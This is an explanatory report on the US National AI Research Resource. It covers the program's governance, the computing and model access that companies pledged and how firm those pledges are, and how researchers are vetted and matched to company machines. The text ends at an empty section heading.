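# Company-run computing in the US National AI Research Resource and who enforces its access rules

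## What is the NAIRR, and who runs which part of it?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US program that gives researchers and teachers free use of computing, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic science, leads it with other agencies and a group of companies, non-profits and philanthropies. It began in January 2024 as a trial called the NAIRR pilot, and NSF is now turning it into a permanent service. NSF's *NAIRR Pilot*, a slide deck from the trial phase, states that the program "does not fund end-user research", so a professor who receives computing time must still pay her students from other funds.

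The program exists mainly because AI research is expensive. In FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* (2026), Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of a bill to write the NAIRR into law, cited the "steep financial costs" of AI research and argued that a public resource would keep a few large companies from shaping the field alone. Several of those companies now supply part of the computing that the program allocates, and run it on their own machines.

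### From a 2020 law to a lasting program

Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* traces the idea for the NAIRR to a letter that pressed for a national AI infrastructure open to academics. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible and draw up a roadmap. The act did not create the NAIRR itself.

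The task force started work in June 2021 with twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. NSF's list of members includes Andrew Moore, then a vice president at Google Cloud; Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center; and Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego. All three helped design a resource in which their institutions later took part. Google became a donor, and the Texas and San Diego computing centers now jointly lead the new NAIRR Operations Center. The task force's final report, in January 2023, proposed building the NAIRR in phases, beginning with a pilot. The task force dissolved that April, 90 days after submitting the report, as Congress had required.

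In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which gave NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot. NSF launched it on 24 January 2024 (Taylor, 2024, *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*). NSF's announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, named ten other federal agencies and 25 partners from outside government. It described the pilot as a "proof of concept" meant to attract the investment that a full-scale NAIRR would need.

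President Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still operating. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an operations center for the NAIRR, and NSF opened a competition to run one that September. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF kept it running and announced the award for the center in September 2026.

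No law yet establishes the NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act, which Booker sponsors, would do so, but Congress had not passed it when FedScoop reported its latest reintroduction in 2026. For now, the NAIRR depends on agency budgets, federal awards to the institutions that run it, and voluntary contributions from partners.

Official pages may now say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to make this change. The legal definition stayed the same. The NAIRR kept its name in the announcement covered by MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026), which dates from late October.

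### How the program measures computing

An approved project receives an **allocation**, which is a fixed amount of a resource to use within a fixed time. Most research allocations last twelve months. According to Bates, one gave the group of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, 5,000 hours on a Texas system called Lonestar to train AI models of how antibodies and other proteins interact.

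On a commercial service, the allocation often comes as **cloud credits**, a prepaid dollar balance that a project can spend only on that company's computing. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* describes compute credits as a voucher that nobody can exchange for cash.

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A **GPU-hour** is one GPU in use for one hour, however fast the chip is. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university class whose 150 students each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks. That comes to 3,000 GPU-hours, or one chip running day and night for 125 days. The unit can be imprecise. Each student in this example needs only half of an NVIDIA A100 chip, or something better, but the total counts every hour on a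 half-chip as a full GPU-hour.

A **FLOP** is more exact. It is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication on a pocket calculator. The total for a training run is

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second that each chip actually performs.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second yields 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour and about 10^22 in 3,000 hours. If the software uses only half the chip's capacity, the FLOP total halves but the GPU-hours stay the same. To work out the size of a training run from its GPU-hours, you therefore also need to know the type of chip and how heavily it was used.

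**Frontier training** means training a model at or near the largest scale in use at the time. A run that counted as frontier training a few years ago may be ordinary today.

The NAIRR has no single unit for measuring its resources. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to state their needs in whatever unit fits the resource: GPU-hours, hours on a whole server, terabytes of storage, credits, US dollars, or tokens (the word fragments AI companies count to meter the use of their models). For at least one overview of the pilot, NSF staff converted GPU time into hours on a reference chip, the A100.

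### Two sets of machines

Whether a machine belongs to the government-funded half of the NAIRR or the company-run half depends on who pays for it and operates it, not on who made its chips. For example, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center runs two computers built by the chip company Cerebras as part of a federally funded system called Neocortex, while Cerebras itself offers similar machines as a private donor.

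On the government side, NSF mostly pays for the systems and universities operate them. Dahan and colleagues listed the systems on offer in January 2026. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois had Delta, with 800 older NVIDIA chips, and DeltaAI, with 456 H100-class chips. Indiana University had Jetstream2, with 360 A100s, Pittsburgh had Bridges-2, and the San Diego and Texas centers and Purdue University also had systems. The listed systems had 1,360 H100 and related Grace Hopper chips in total. NAIRR users share some of these systems with users of ACCESS, an older NSF program that allocates time on academic supercomputers. Newer hardware is on the way. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine* reported in October 2026 on Nexus, a system in Atlanta that NSF supported with $20 million and that will also serve the NAIRR.

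The Department of Energy was the other large public contributor of computing. At first it offered time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, a collection of specialised AI machines from four makers. The January 2026 list still included the Testbed but not Summit, although NSF's program page still listed the Department's original pledge of Summit in July 2026.

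Companies contribute by letting researchers use their commercial services and covering the cost. Some offer cloud computing, which is rented time on chips in their data centers. Others offer access to a finished model, which the researcher can send questions to without controlling any chips. In January 2026 the available clouds were Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park, and IBM with its partners, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Groq and SambaNova provided model services. Dahan and colleagues marked the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the Argonne computing facility's published version of the 2024 call for proposals, had warned applicants that resources might become unavailable once projects had taken up what a contributor had committed.

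### Who does what

The pilot never had a single operator. NSF describes its governance as "light-weight", and the work falls to several bodies.

| Actor | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Federal science agency | Leads the program; funds university systems and the teams that run the pilot |
| Steering Committee | Representatives of the contributing federal agencies | Names members of the Program Management Office, advises it and reviews its work |
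| Program Management Office (PMO) | Federal staff, based at NSF | Recruits partners, funds the operating teams, sets policy on partners and allocations |
| Partner agencies | Energy, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and others | Contribute machines, datasets or expertise |
| Operating teams | Groups working under federal grants or cooperative agreements | Run the website, manage allocations, help users |
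| Resource providers | University centers, national laboratories, companies | Operate the machines and services that researchers use |
| Private sector partners | Companies, non-profits, philanthropies | Give resources in kind |
| Principal investigators (PIs) and their institutions | Researchers who lead projects, and their employers | Apply, answer for their team members, report on progress |
| NAIRR Operations Center | San Diego and Texas computing centers, from September 2026 | Gradually takes over the operating teams' work |

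This section takes its formal definitions from NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the notice that opened the competition for the Operations Center, and its account of the pilot's committees from the NAIRR Pilot's governance page. The notice uses the name "Project Management Office", while the governance page uses "Program Management Office".

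The terms "resource provider" and "private sector partner" are easy to confuse because many companies are both. Microsoft gives credits and also runs the cloud where researchers spend them. Intel is a partner because it pledged technical training for people who work on its hardware, but it does not operate any computing resources for NAIRR. The University of Texas center is a resource provider and has never been a private sector partner, since its NAIRR systems run on federal money.

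Of the pilot's three operating teams, which it called working groups, one managed requests and allocations and coordinated usage reporting, another built the website, and the third helped new users get started. They relied heavily on systems that NSF had already paid for. The Pittsburgh center's *NAIRR FAQ* sends applicants to an online request system called XRAS, which ACCESS's *Our team* credits to that program's own developers. Staff roles also overlapped. Maytal Dahan, who presented the January 2026 overview, worked at the Texas center, which operates several NAIRR systems. She was also part of the pilot's coordination office and its website team, and she is now one of the leaders of the Operations Center.

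The academic half of the NAIRR is a fairly close community connected by federal awards, and NSF can attach conditions to the money it pays a university center. Companies joined under what *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), by a former director of the NSF office that houses the PMO, calls "a new multi-lateral model based on voluntary in-kind contributions". In-kind contributions are gifts of services instead of money. NSF has much less to bargain with when a donor receives no federal payment for its gift.

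### How large it has become

Published counts of the program's size differ, partly because they have different dates and partly because they measure different things. The most recent are in NSF's notice of the Operations Center award and the San Diego center's release about it, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

| Date | Projects or teams | Federal agencies besides NSF | Partners outside government | Source |
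|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Launch | 10 | 25 | NSF |
| About October 2024 | Over 150 awards | 12 | Over 25 | Bates |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | 13 | 26 | Antypas |
| Mid-2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators | 14 | 28 | NSF |
| July 2026 | Over 600 research projects | 13 | 28 | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | Not stated | Over 25 | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Not stated | Not stated | Bruch |

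The NSF page's July 2026 count of 600 projects was probably out of date, so the jump to 800 by September probably doesn't reflect real growth. In July the page still described the competition for the Operations Center as newly open, although the deadline for proposals had passed in February. The gap between 800 and 900 may exist because Bruch includes teachers, whom NSF's figure for research projects may leave out.

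The best figures on the balance between the two halves come from Antypas, who reported that 266 projects had support from federal agencies and 172 had support from industry by 31 March 2025. These add up to 438, well above the 350 projects approved at about that time, so many teams were using both kinds of machine. Antypas also noted that the largest computing awards had gone to projects in collaboration with industry and the Department of Energy.

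## What have companies contributed, and how firm are their commitments?

Companies contribute to the NAIRR through gifts, which range from cloud credits and whole blocks of servers to software licences. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, told applicants that the company offers were "so new we're still trying to decide how to classify them". It helps to sort them by how much the researcher controls, because the company can limit or switch off the rest.

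### What each company pledged

NSF lists what every partner promised during the pilot. The table gives the main pledges of computing, models and hosted tools, with their status in Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 overview.

| Form | Partner | Pledge | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Microsoft | $20 million on Azure | Open |
| Cloud credits | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Credits for at least 20 projects | On pause |
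| Time on a company's cluster | NVIDIA | $24 million of DGX Cloud, within $30 million of overall support | On pause |
| Time on a company's cluster | Cerebras | Systems of up to four exaFLOPs | Open |
| Time on a company's cluster | Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | Open |
| Model access | OpenAI | Up to $1 million for research on safety, evaluation and social effects; up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions | Open |
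| Model access | Anthropic | Its Claude model for 10 researchers on climate projects | Open |
| Model access | Groq | Up to 10 research teams | Open |
| Software and hosted tools | Hugging Face | 100 compute grants | Open |
| Software and hosted tools | Weights & Biases | Free academic licences | Open |
| Classroom accounts | Vocareum | $2.4 million in notebooks and cloud use for 20,000 students | Open for classes |

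Credits give researchers the most freedom, letting them choose their machines, software and hours and train their own models. The company still sets the prices and decides which machines the credits can buy. Microsoft keeps its A100 chips with fast InfiniBand links, the kind of setup large training runs need, for "select" NAIRR projects, and it prefers teams that can start immediately and keep the chips fully in use. Other teams can rent smaller machines with up to four A100s or two H100s each, and can run several at once.

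NVIDIA's gift is closer to the loan of a whole machine. According to AIwire (2024), NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, a supercomputing service the company hosts, was for projects that needed a dedicated cluster of 32 servers for weeks or months. A DGX server normally holds eight GPUs, so one project would have 256 GPUs to itself and could use about 184,000 GPU-hours in a month. The other $6 million of NVIDIA's pledge presumably covers the workshops and the software licences for the national supercomputing centers that NSF's entry also lists. If so, part of NVIDIA's gift runs on government-funded machines.

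The million GPU-hours come from Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined after the launch, and NSF specified that the chips are H100s. That is enough to keep 114 chips busy for a year. Voltage Park bought about 24,000 H100s when it started, so the gift amounts to less than two days of the whole fleet. The non-profit research group EleutherAI offered a smaller block of 100,000 GPU-hours for a single purpose, which was to help researchers train a foundation model for science. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.)

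A model service gives the researcher the least control, because the company keeps the model's parameters, chooses the version and can retire it. Some services allow a little more. SambaNova, for example, offered to let NAIRR researchers fine-tune the models it hosts by training them on extra examples, though nobody can train a large new model from scratch this way. Meta's pledge instead supports research on the Llama models, whose parameters anyone can download under Meta's licence and run elsewhere.

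A company can donate software without providing access to its own machines. Weights & Biases makes tools that track training runs, and teams can use them with chips from any provider. AMD, like Intel, pledged expertise but no computing. It promised to help people who run software on its chips.

### What the figures measure

Seven partners put a dollar value on their gifts, and these add up to about $57 million. Microsoft and NVIDIA account for $50 million of it. The total leaves out AWS, Cerebras and Voltage Park, which gave no dollar value, so it understates the companies' share of the computing.

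The donors set these values themselves. The $20 million figure comes from Microsoft's launch-day blog post, *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), and covers only the credits, not the models and research tools Microsoft also offered. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* describes the $30 million as "technology contributions over two years". Neither company explained how it reached its number. Companies usually count credits at the price a customer would pay, which is more than the service costs them to provide.

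The amount of research that OpenAI's $1 million pledge can support depends on the company's prices. In a sample application from Michael and Middelkoop, a team asks for $16,000 of usage over a year to run a public data service on an OpenAI model, based on prices at the time of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The pledge would support about 60 similar projects. If OpenAI halved its prices, the pledge would buy twice as many tokens, and if researchers moved to a more expensive model, it would buy fewer.

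Cerebras's figure of "four exaFLOPs" must mean a speed of four exaFLOPs, or 4 × 10^18 operations, per second. If it were a total, a single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would finish in a little over an hour. The figure gives the speed of the machines but not how long anyone may use them, so nobody can work out how much computing the contribution amounts to.

Most of the pledges also set a maximum but no minimum. OpenAI promised "up to" $1 million and Groq promised access for "up to" ten teams, so either could give much less and still keep its promise. AWS is unusual in setting a minimum of 20 projects, but it didn't specify a dollar amount, and a project could be tiny. Hewlett Packard Enterprise committed to even less, since NSF lists the company's offer of supercomputer time as a "proposed contribution" for a possible expansion of the pilot.

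### Deep Partnerships

For most allocations, a researcher proposes a project and the program finds a machine for it. In the Deep Partnerships track, which the pilot added in 2025, a company first announces the kind of project it wants to work on, and researchers apply to join. Each company sets its own deadlines and expectations. The researcher gets help from the company's engineers as well as access to its machines, and the company gets a say in the research agenda that it does not have when it only contributes credits.

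In August 2025, Microsoft opened the largest known call, for "grand challenge" projects in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. It offered access to Microsoft Discovery, a system of AI agents for research and development. The University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) states that Microsoft planned to support up to three projects, each with credits worth up to $3.5 million. But *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025), from AIM-AHEAD, a consortium that trains health researchers in AI, mentions up to $3.5 million "for research teams", which could mean each team or all of them together.

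The limit was probably per project. UCF gives the number of projects and applies the amount to each one, and AIM-AHEAD's looser wording fits that reading. By UCF's account, the call was worth up to $10.5 million, more than half of the $20 million Microsoft originally pledged to the whole pilot. Microsoft has not said publicly whether the credits came out of that pledge.

Microsoft's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025), a page last updated in March 2026, names seven finalists, although UCF had reported a maximum of three projects. Three work on diseases of the brain and nervous system, including one at Massachusetts General Hospital that plans to train a foundation model for finding treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Two work on materials and two on chip design. Microsoft gives no amounts. It calls the seven "finalists" under the heading "Grand Challenge Awards", so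 it isn't clear that all of them received credits. If they all did, and Microsoft kept to $10.5 million, the average would be $1.5 million.

Teams had to use whatever credits they received quickly. AIM-AHEAD gives the project period as 1 October 2025 to 15 June 2026, and UCF reports that the credits had to be used by the end date. A team that spent the spring preparing its data could lose credits Microsoft had formally awarded.

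IBM's partnership was smaller and more open. IBM worked with Red Hat, a software company it owns, and the Mass Open Cloud, a shared research cloud. All three belong to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025) told applicants to plan projects that would end by 1 July 2026. Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* reports that the partners chose eight university projects and began work with them in December. The list in the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* includes a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle both images and text, and University of Illinois projects on making AI agents more reliable and on using computer memory more efficiently.

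IBM gave more than it first promised. It originally pledged datasets, benchmarks, models and expert help, but by September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop had listed "IBM & Partners" among the NAIRR's cloud providers. The AI Alliance stated that the Mass Open Cloud stores data on how its machines are running and shares it with all researchers who use the cloud.

### The offers on pause

In January 2026, the pause on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud had already lasted at least sixteen weeks, since Michael and Middelkoop had shown all three under the same heading on 29 September 2025.

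Cloud resources from AWS, NVIDIA and Google had probably all been usable at some point. Iowa State University's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists AWS and NVIDIA among the partners whose resources researchers could request when the pilot began taking applications for the company offers. AIwire, citing the San Diego center, reported in December 2024 that NVIDIA had contributed significant DGX Cloud resources. The evidence for Google is less clear. Its pledge on NSF's list covers licences for Colab, an online programming notebook, and cooperation through its Kaggle and Data Commons services, but no Google Cloud credits, so Google must have added its cloud separately.

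Neither the program nor the companies seem to have given a reason for the pause. The simplest explanation is that researchers had used up what the companies promised, a risk noted in the 2024 call for proposals. The pause had begun by late September 2025, before NVIDIA's two-year commitment ended in January 2026, so the end of that commitment does not explain it. NVIDIA may also have wanted its machines back for paying customers, but no public evidence supports that.

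Two of the paused companies soon returned through CloudBank, a service led by the San Diego center that gives researchers accounts on commercial clouds. ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail*, in a copy from September 2026, lists a version called CloudBank Research as in operation since 5 December 2025. NAIRR applicants can request CloudBank Research, which awards teams dollar amounts to spend on AWS, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud or Azure. NSF called CloudBank a "critical ingredient" of the NAIRR.

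CloudBank appears to be federally funded. The San Diego center (SDSC, 2025) explained that researchers would use the commercial clouds free of charge "just as they do any other NSF-funded computational resource". If that is right, Amazon and Google went from donating cloud time to selling it, which gives NSF some influence over them as a paying customer. Microsoft now also directs NAIRR researchers who want Azure to CloudBank, but it does not explain whether any of its donated credits still reach them that way. NVIDIA's DGX Cloud is not among CloudBank's four clouds.

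No public figures appear to show how much of each company's pledge researchers received. Antypas counted 172 projects with industry support by March 2025, which shows that companies did contribute, but the count doesn't distinguish a small software licence from a month on 256 chips. The status of DGX Cloud in late 2026 is also unknown. NSF's July 2026 page still listed NVIDIA's full $30 million pledge, with no note that applicants had been unable to request the cloud part in January.

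### What holds a company to its pledge

Neither NSF nor any company seems to have published an agreement that sets out the terms of a gift. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only an NSF email address for companies that want to contribute. The public therefore cannot tell whether a pledge rests on a contract, a memorandum of understanding or a letter of commitment.

The National Science Foundation Act of 1950, which created NSF, lets the agency acquire property by gift. It also lets NSF use donated money if the donor requires only that the money serve the agency's general purposes. Cloud credits fit these terms poorly because they are not money, and some donors attached much narrower conditions, such as Anthropic's limit to climate projects.

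More likely, the companies contribute directly to the researchers and NSF only arranges the match. The allocation process works this way in practice. After the program selects a project, the provider and the research team set up access between themselves, which takes one to three weeks. An unpublished agreement could still bind the companies more tightly than this suggests.

The legal form of a commitment matters if a company withdraws. US courts generally do not enforce a promise to make a gift, although they may if someone relied on the promise and suffered a loss as a result. A signed agreement in which NSF gave the company something in return would be harder to abandon.

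It is also mostly unclear how long the commitments last. NVIDIA's two-year commitment ended in January 2026. Microsoft's launch announcement set no end date, and NSF's list gives none for any partner. NSF introduced Voltage Park's gift as part of a two-year proof of concept, which has ended. NSF has kept the program running, but that does not oblige companies to keep contributing. NSF now says the partners "committed to the NAIRR during its pilot phase", which leaves open whether they have promised anything to the permanent service.

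Companies do have reasons to keep contributing. NVIDIA wrote that it would use insights from NAIRR researchers to improve its technology, and UCF told applicants for Microsoft's credits in its notice to expect follow-up interviews about their experience. A company that trains thousands of students on its tools may also win future customers. These motives can support a gift for years, but they depend on the company's plans, and NSF can do little if those plans change.

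### When a contributor changes hands

A takeover can quickly change those plans. In September 2026 NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software, for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that NVIDIA promised to keep the platform open, but neither company seems to have announced what will happen to the 100 compute grants that Hugging Face pledged to the NAIRR.

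An ordinary purchase of a company's shares leaves its contracts in force, so Hugging Face would still owe whatever it had formally agreed to give. If the pledge was only a statement of intent, the new owner could drop it without breaking any agreement. Outsiders can't tell which applies without seeing the text.

Earlier deals offer some reassurance. CoreWeave, a cloud company, bought Weights & Biases in 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed the Weights & Biases offer on 22 January 2026. Their list also included the cloud of Voltage Park, which a non-profit fund had financed and which merged that month with Lightning AI, a software company. But the list came too soon after the merger to show whether the new company will deliver the rest of the million GPU-hours.

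## Who decides which researchers may use a company's machines?

In the NAIRR's ordinary track, reviewers decide whether a project deserves computing, and a committee that includes the companies decides which machine it gets. The company or a service acting for it then opens the accounts. Companies have more say in the Deep Partnerships track, where they choose the research topics and, it seems, the winners.

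### Who is eligible

According to Dahan and colleagues, the rules as of January 2026 require a research project or course to have an AI component and to finish using its resources within twelve months. The principal investigator and every other user must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States, and the team must make its results public.

*National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Overview* (Antypas and Suarez, July 2024) lists the eligible organisations as universities; non-profits; federal agencies and research centers; state, local and tribal agencies; and startups or small businesses with federal grants. Dahan and colleagues told applicants that commercial entities "may be eligible" but did not mention a federal grant or explain how the program decides.

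The location rule requires only that the organisation be in the United States, so a doctoral student at a US university who spends the summer abroad seems to meet it. The program is stricter about classroom allocations, requiring all teachers and students to be physically in the country.

Most resources are open to people who are not US citizens. A few require citizenship, though Dahan and colleagues did not name them. They are probably federal, since restrictions at some federal facilities are why the program asks for team members' citizenship.

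### From proposal to login

Suppose a biologist at a state university wants to use a company's chips to train a model that finds signs of disease in medical scans. Her request goes through five steps.

| Step | Who decides | What they check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of up to three pages | Probably the operating team that manages requests | AI component, employer, institutional email address | Any time |
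| Peer review | At least two reviewers | Scientific merit, feasibility, the team's experience, size of the request | About monthly |
| Matching | A committee with a representative of every resource provider | Which machine suits the project and has room | After review |
| Notification | The operating team sends the result | Nothing further | Within three months |
| Onboarding | The resource provider | Varies by provider; can include identity and citizenship | One to three weeks |

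The proposal is shorter and narrower than a grant application, and Antypas and Suarez reminded applicants that it was "Not an NSF Proposal!" The biologist states her scientific goal, estimates the computing she needs, describes the help she wants and lists her whole team, including students, with their titles, employers and roles.

Reviewers then judge the request on its fit with the program's focus areas, its readiness, its technical feasibility, its need for NAIRR resources, the team's experience and its estimate of the computing required. These six criteria don't cover who the team members are or where they work, so the program's staff must check that separately or rely on what the applicant says.

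Part of the screening relies on institutional email addresses. ALCF's version of the 2024 call ruled out requests from personal addresses such as Gmail. A university address is decent evidence of a person's employer, but weak evidence of their location and no evidence of their citizenship.

It is unclear who reviews the applications. For the first call, the NAIRR Pilot warned applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several "participating sites" would review their requests. Dahan and colleagues call the current process peer review but do not specify whether company employees can take part.

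Applicants now wait longer for a decision. In its 2024 call, the program promised to decide by the end of the month on requests received by the 15th. By that July, Antypas and Suarez were telling applicants to expect a wait of about six weeks, and a decision can now take up to three months. Researchers who only want to test a machine can use a faster start-up track, which gives them one resource for up to three months. They submit an online form, with an optional one-page document, and get a decision within two weeks.

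### What the companies can see

Companies enter the ordinary process through the matching committee. Dahan and colleagues listed 17 offers from companies and non-profits in January 2026, three of them on pause. If every provider does send a representative, more than a dozen people from outside government and the universities sit on the committee.

The committee can change the amount of computing a project receives or move the project to another machine if reviewers recommend this or a resource is in short supply. The published process gives companies no formal veto, but a company could probably still refuse a project because only the company can open accounts on its systems. Microsoft has not explained who picks the "select" projects that can use its best-connected chips.

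Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the program to hide their requests from non-government partners. This implies that companies can normally see requests, possibly including those for machines they do not own. It also means the biologist cannot hide her request from companies if she asks for even one company's chips.

A researcher who plans to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for security flaws needs access to both, so each company may learn her plans before she starts, including what she intends to do with its competitor's model. The program could limit this by showing each company only the requests that concern it, but it has not published such a rule.

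The older NSF program, ACCESS, has clearer confidentiality rules. It shows requests and reviews only to the applicants, ACCESS and NSF staff, representatives of resource providers, and panel members without a conflict of interest. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also bans uploading allocation proposals to AI tools that NSF has not approved. Under the NAIRR process, the companies that make such tools may be reading proposals directly.

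### How resources add their own rules

Researchers who meet the program's general rules may still be ineligible for a particular machine. ALCF warned applicants that individual resources might have different eligibility rules, which the program would consider when assigning projects.

Microsoft and ALCF, a facility at a Department of Energy laboratory, have nearly identical written eligibility rules, presumably because both copied the program's text. Both ask for US-based researchers from the same list of US-based institutions. Microsoft also encourages applications from teams in rural areas, at minority-serving institutions and in states that receive little federal research money.

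Department of Energy laboratories normally have to approve foreign nationals before giving them access, even to unclassified systems, whereas Microsoft's criteria do not mention citizenship. A foreign student could therefore have to wait for approval at Argonne while meeting every published condition for using Microsoft's cloud.

University centers also set their own access rules. From 6 January 2026, TACC, the Texas center, required every user to have an approved institutional affiliation and a matching email address. It planned to deactivate accounts that used general email services such as Gmail or China's QQ. Jetstream2, the Indiana University system, blocks internet addresses from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. This stops casual logins, but someone could get around it with a VPN.

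### When the company chooses the projects

In the Deep Partnerships track, companies set the subjects before anyone applies, though Dahan and colleagues noted that the eligibility rules are similar to those of the ordinary track. Microsoft's August 2025 call was open to any subject, but the company told applicants that it was particularly interested in its three grand challenges, one of which was "chip design through trustworthy agentic systems". UCF announced the call on 22 August and gave the deadline as 15 September, which left research groups a little over three weeks to design a project around Microsoft's interests.

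The seven finalists match those interests closely. Five have "agentic" in their titles and suit Microsoft Discovery, the agent system that Microsoft wanted researchers to try. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because agents were a fashionable subject in 2025 and applicants naturally tailor their proposals to the call. But it does show that the company's priorities shaped the projects.

Microsoft has not explained who selected the finalists or whether outside reviewers had a vote. But researchers know that this track means working with a company, and they can use the ordinary track if they would rather not.

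### Who checks the rest of the team

A PI's name and employer are easy to verify, since most universities have public staff pages. The students and collaborators on her project are harder to check. The proposal lists the full team, but a project can last a year, and people who join during that time won't be on the original list.

CloudBank helps decide which researchers may use the Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft clouds. UCF's *NSF DCL 22-087 funding available to current CISE awardees* (2024) shows that CloudBank was already managing NAIRR awards on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds in September 2024. So even when companies were donating the computing, at least some researchers got access through a university-run service.

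According to ACCESS's *CloudBank Research*, CloudBank automatically creates accounts on the clouds a project asked for once onboarding is complete. The project then manages which authorised users can reach those accounts, and the users log in with their ACCESS credentials. The cloud company relies on that login and may never do its own check on the person.

To tie each login to a real person, ACCESS requires users to give verifiable details of their identity and employer, use a current work email address, hold only one ID and accept the rules again every year. ACCESS makes the PI responsible for vetting everyone she adds, attesting that each ID belongs to the right person and removing people once they lose their authorisation. She can let a co-PI or a project manager add users for her.

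Some of these duties may not apply to NAIRR projects. Anyone who logs in with an ACCESS ID has accepted the general rules, but the vetting duties are for PIs who apply for ACCESS allocations. A PI who received CloudBank credits through the NAIRR could argue that the vetting duties do not cover her.

Less is known about companies that open accounts themselves. Voltage Park, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published how they check NAIRR team members, or whether a PI must tell them when a new student joins. They may trust the PI's list, or they may run the same checks they run on paying customers, which could be stricter than anything ACCESS does.

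### Research security

NSF attaches its main protections against foreign misuse of research to its grants. Applicants for NSF funding must submit standard biographical sketches and disclose their other support, including contracts linked to programs sponsored by foreign governments. Universities that receive NSF money must also report financial support worth $50,000 or more from countries of concern each year. NSF's *Important Notice* limits this reporting duty to direct recipients of NSF funding. Computing time from the NAIRR is not funding, so a university that received only an allocation would not have to report.

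NSF does some screening of allocations on the supercomputers it pays for. In September 2025, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) announced that principal investigators and users needed institutional email addresses that matched their affiliations, in line with NSF guidance. A week later, ACCESS (2025) barred users associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on any of several US government lists, to comply with what it called "updated NSF policy". These lists include foreign organisations subject to special export controls and Chinese companies that the Defense Department links to China's military.

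The principal investigator must do much of the screening. She has to make sure that none of her users falls under a research-security ban from NSF or another federal agency, which means checking her collaborators' employers against long government lists. ACCESS has not described any automatic check that would catch her mistakes.

These rules followed wider concern about who could get access. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* reported that Representative John Moolenaar had asked NSF to revoke China-linked entities' access to its ACCESS program. Researchers outside the United States could use ACCESS if a US-based researcher led the project. They still can, provided that this principal investigator (PI) has a real role and does not act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. The NAIRR's own rule is tighter, because every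 user has to work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but a PI could still undermine it by adding someone ineligible.

In July 2026, NSF announced plans for a stricter grant policy, according to the University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It would prohibit senior staff on NSF awards from collaborating with organisations on the government's restricted lists. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* reports that NSF intends to introduce the policy in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The policy apparently would not cover NAIRR users who have no NSF grant.

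NSF does not fund the machines a company donates, so it has little basis for imposing the same screening on that company. It could, however, make screening a condition of joining the program, and it has told the new Operations Center to set security requirements for users and partners. CloudBank already applies ACCESS's rules to the clouds it covers, at least for logins.

### Whether companies should have a say

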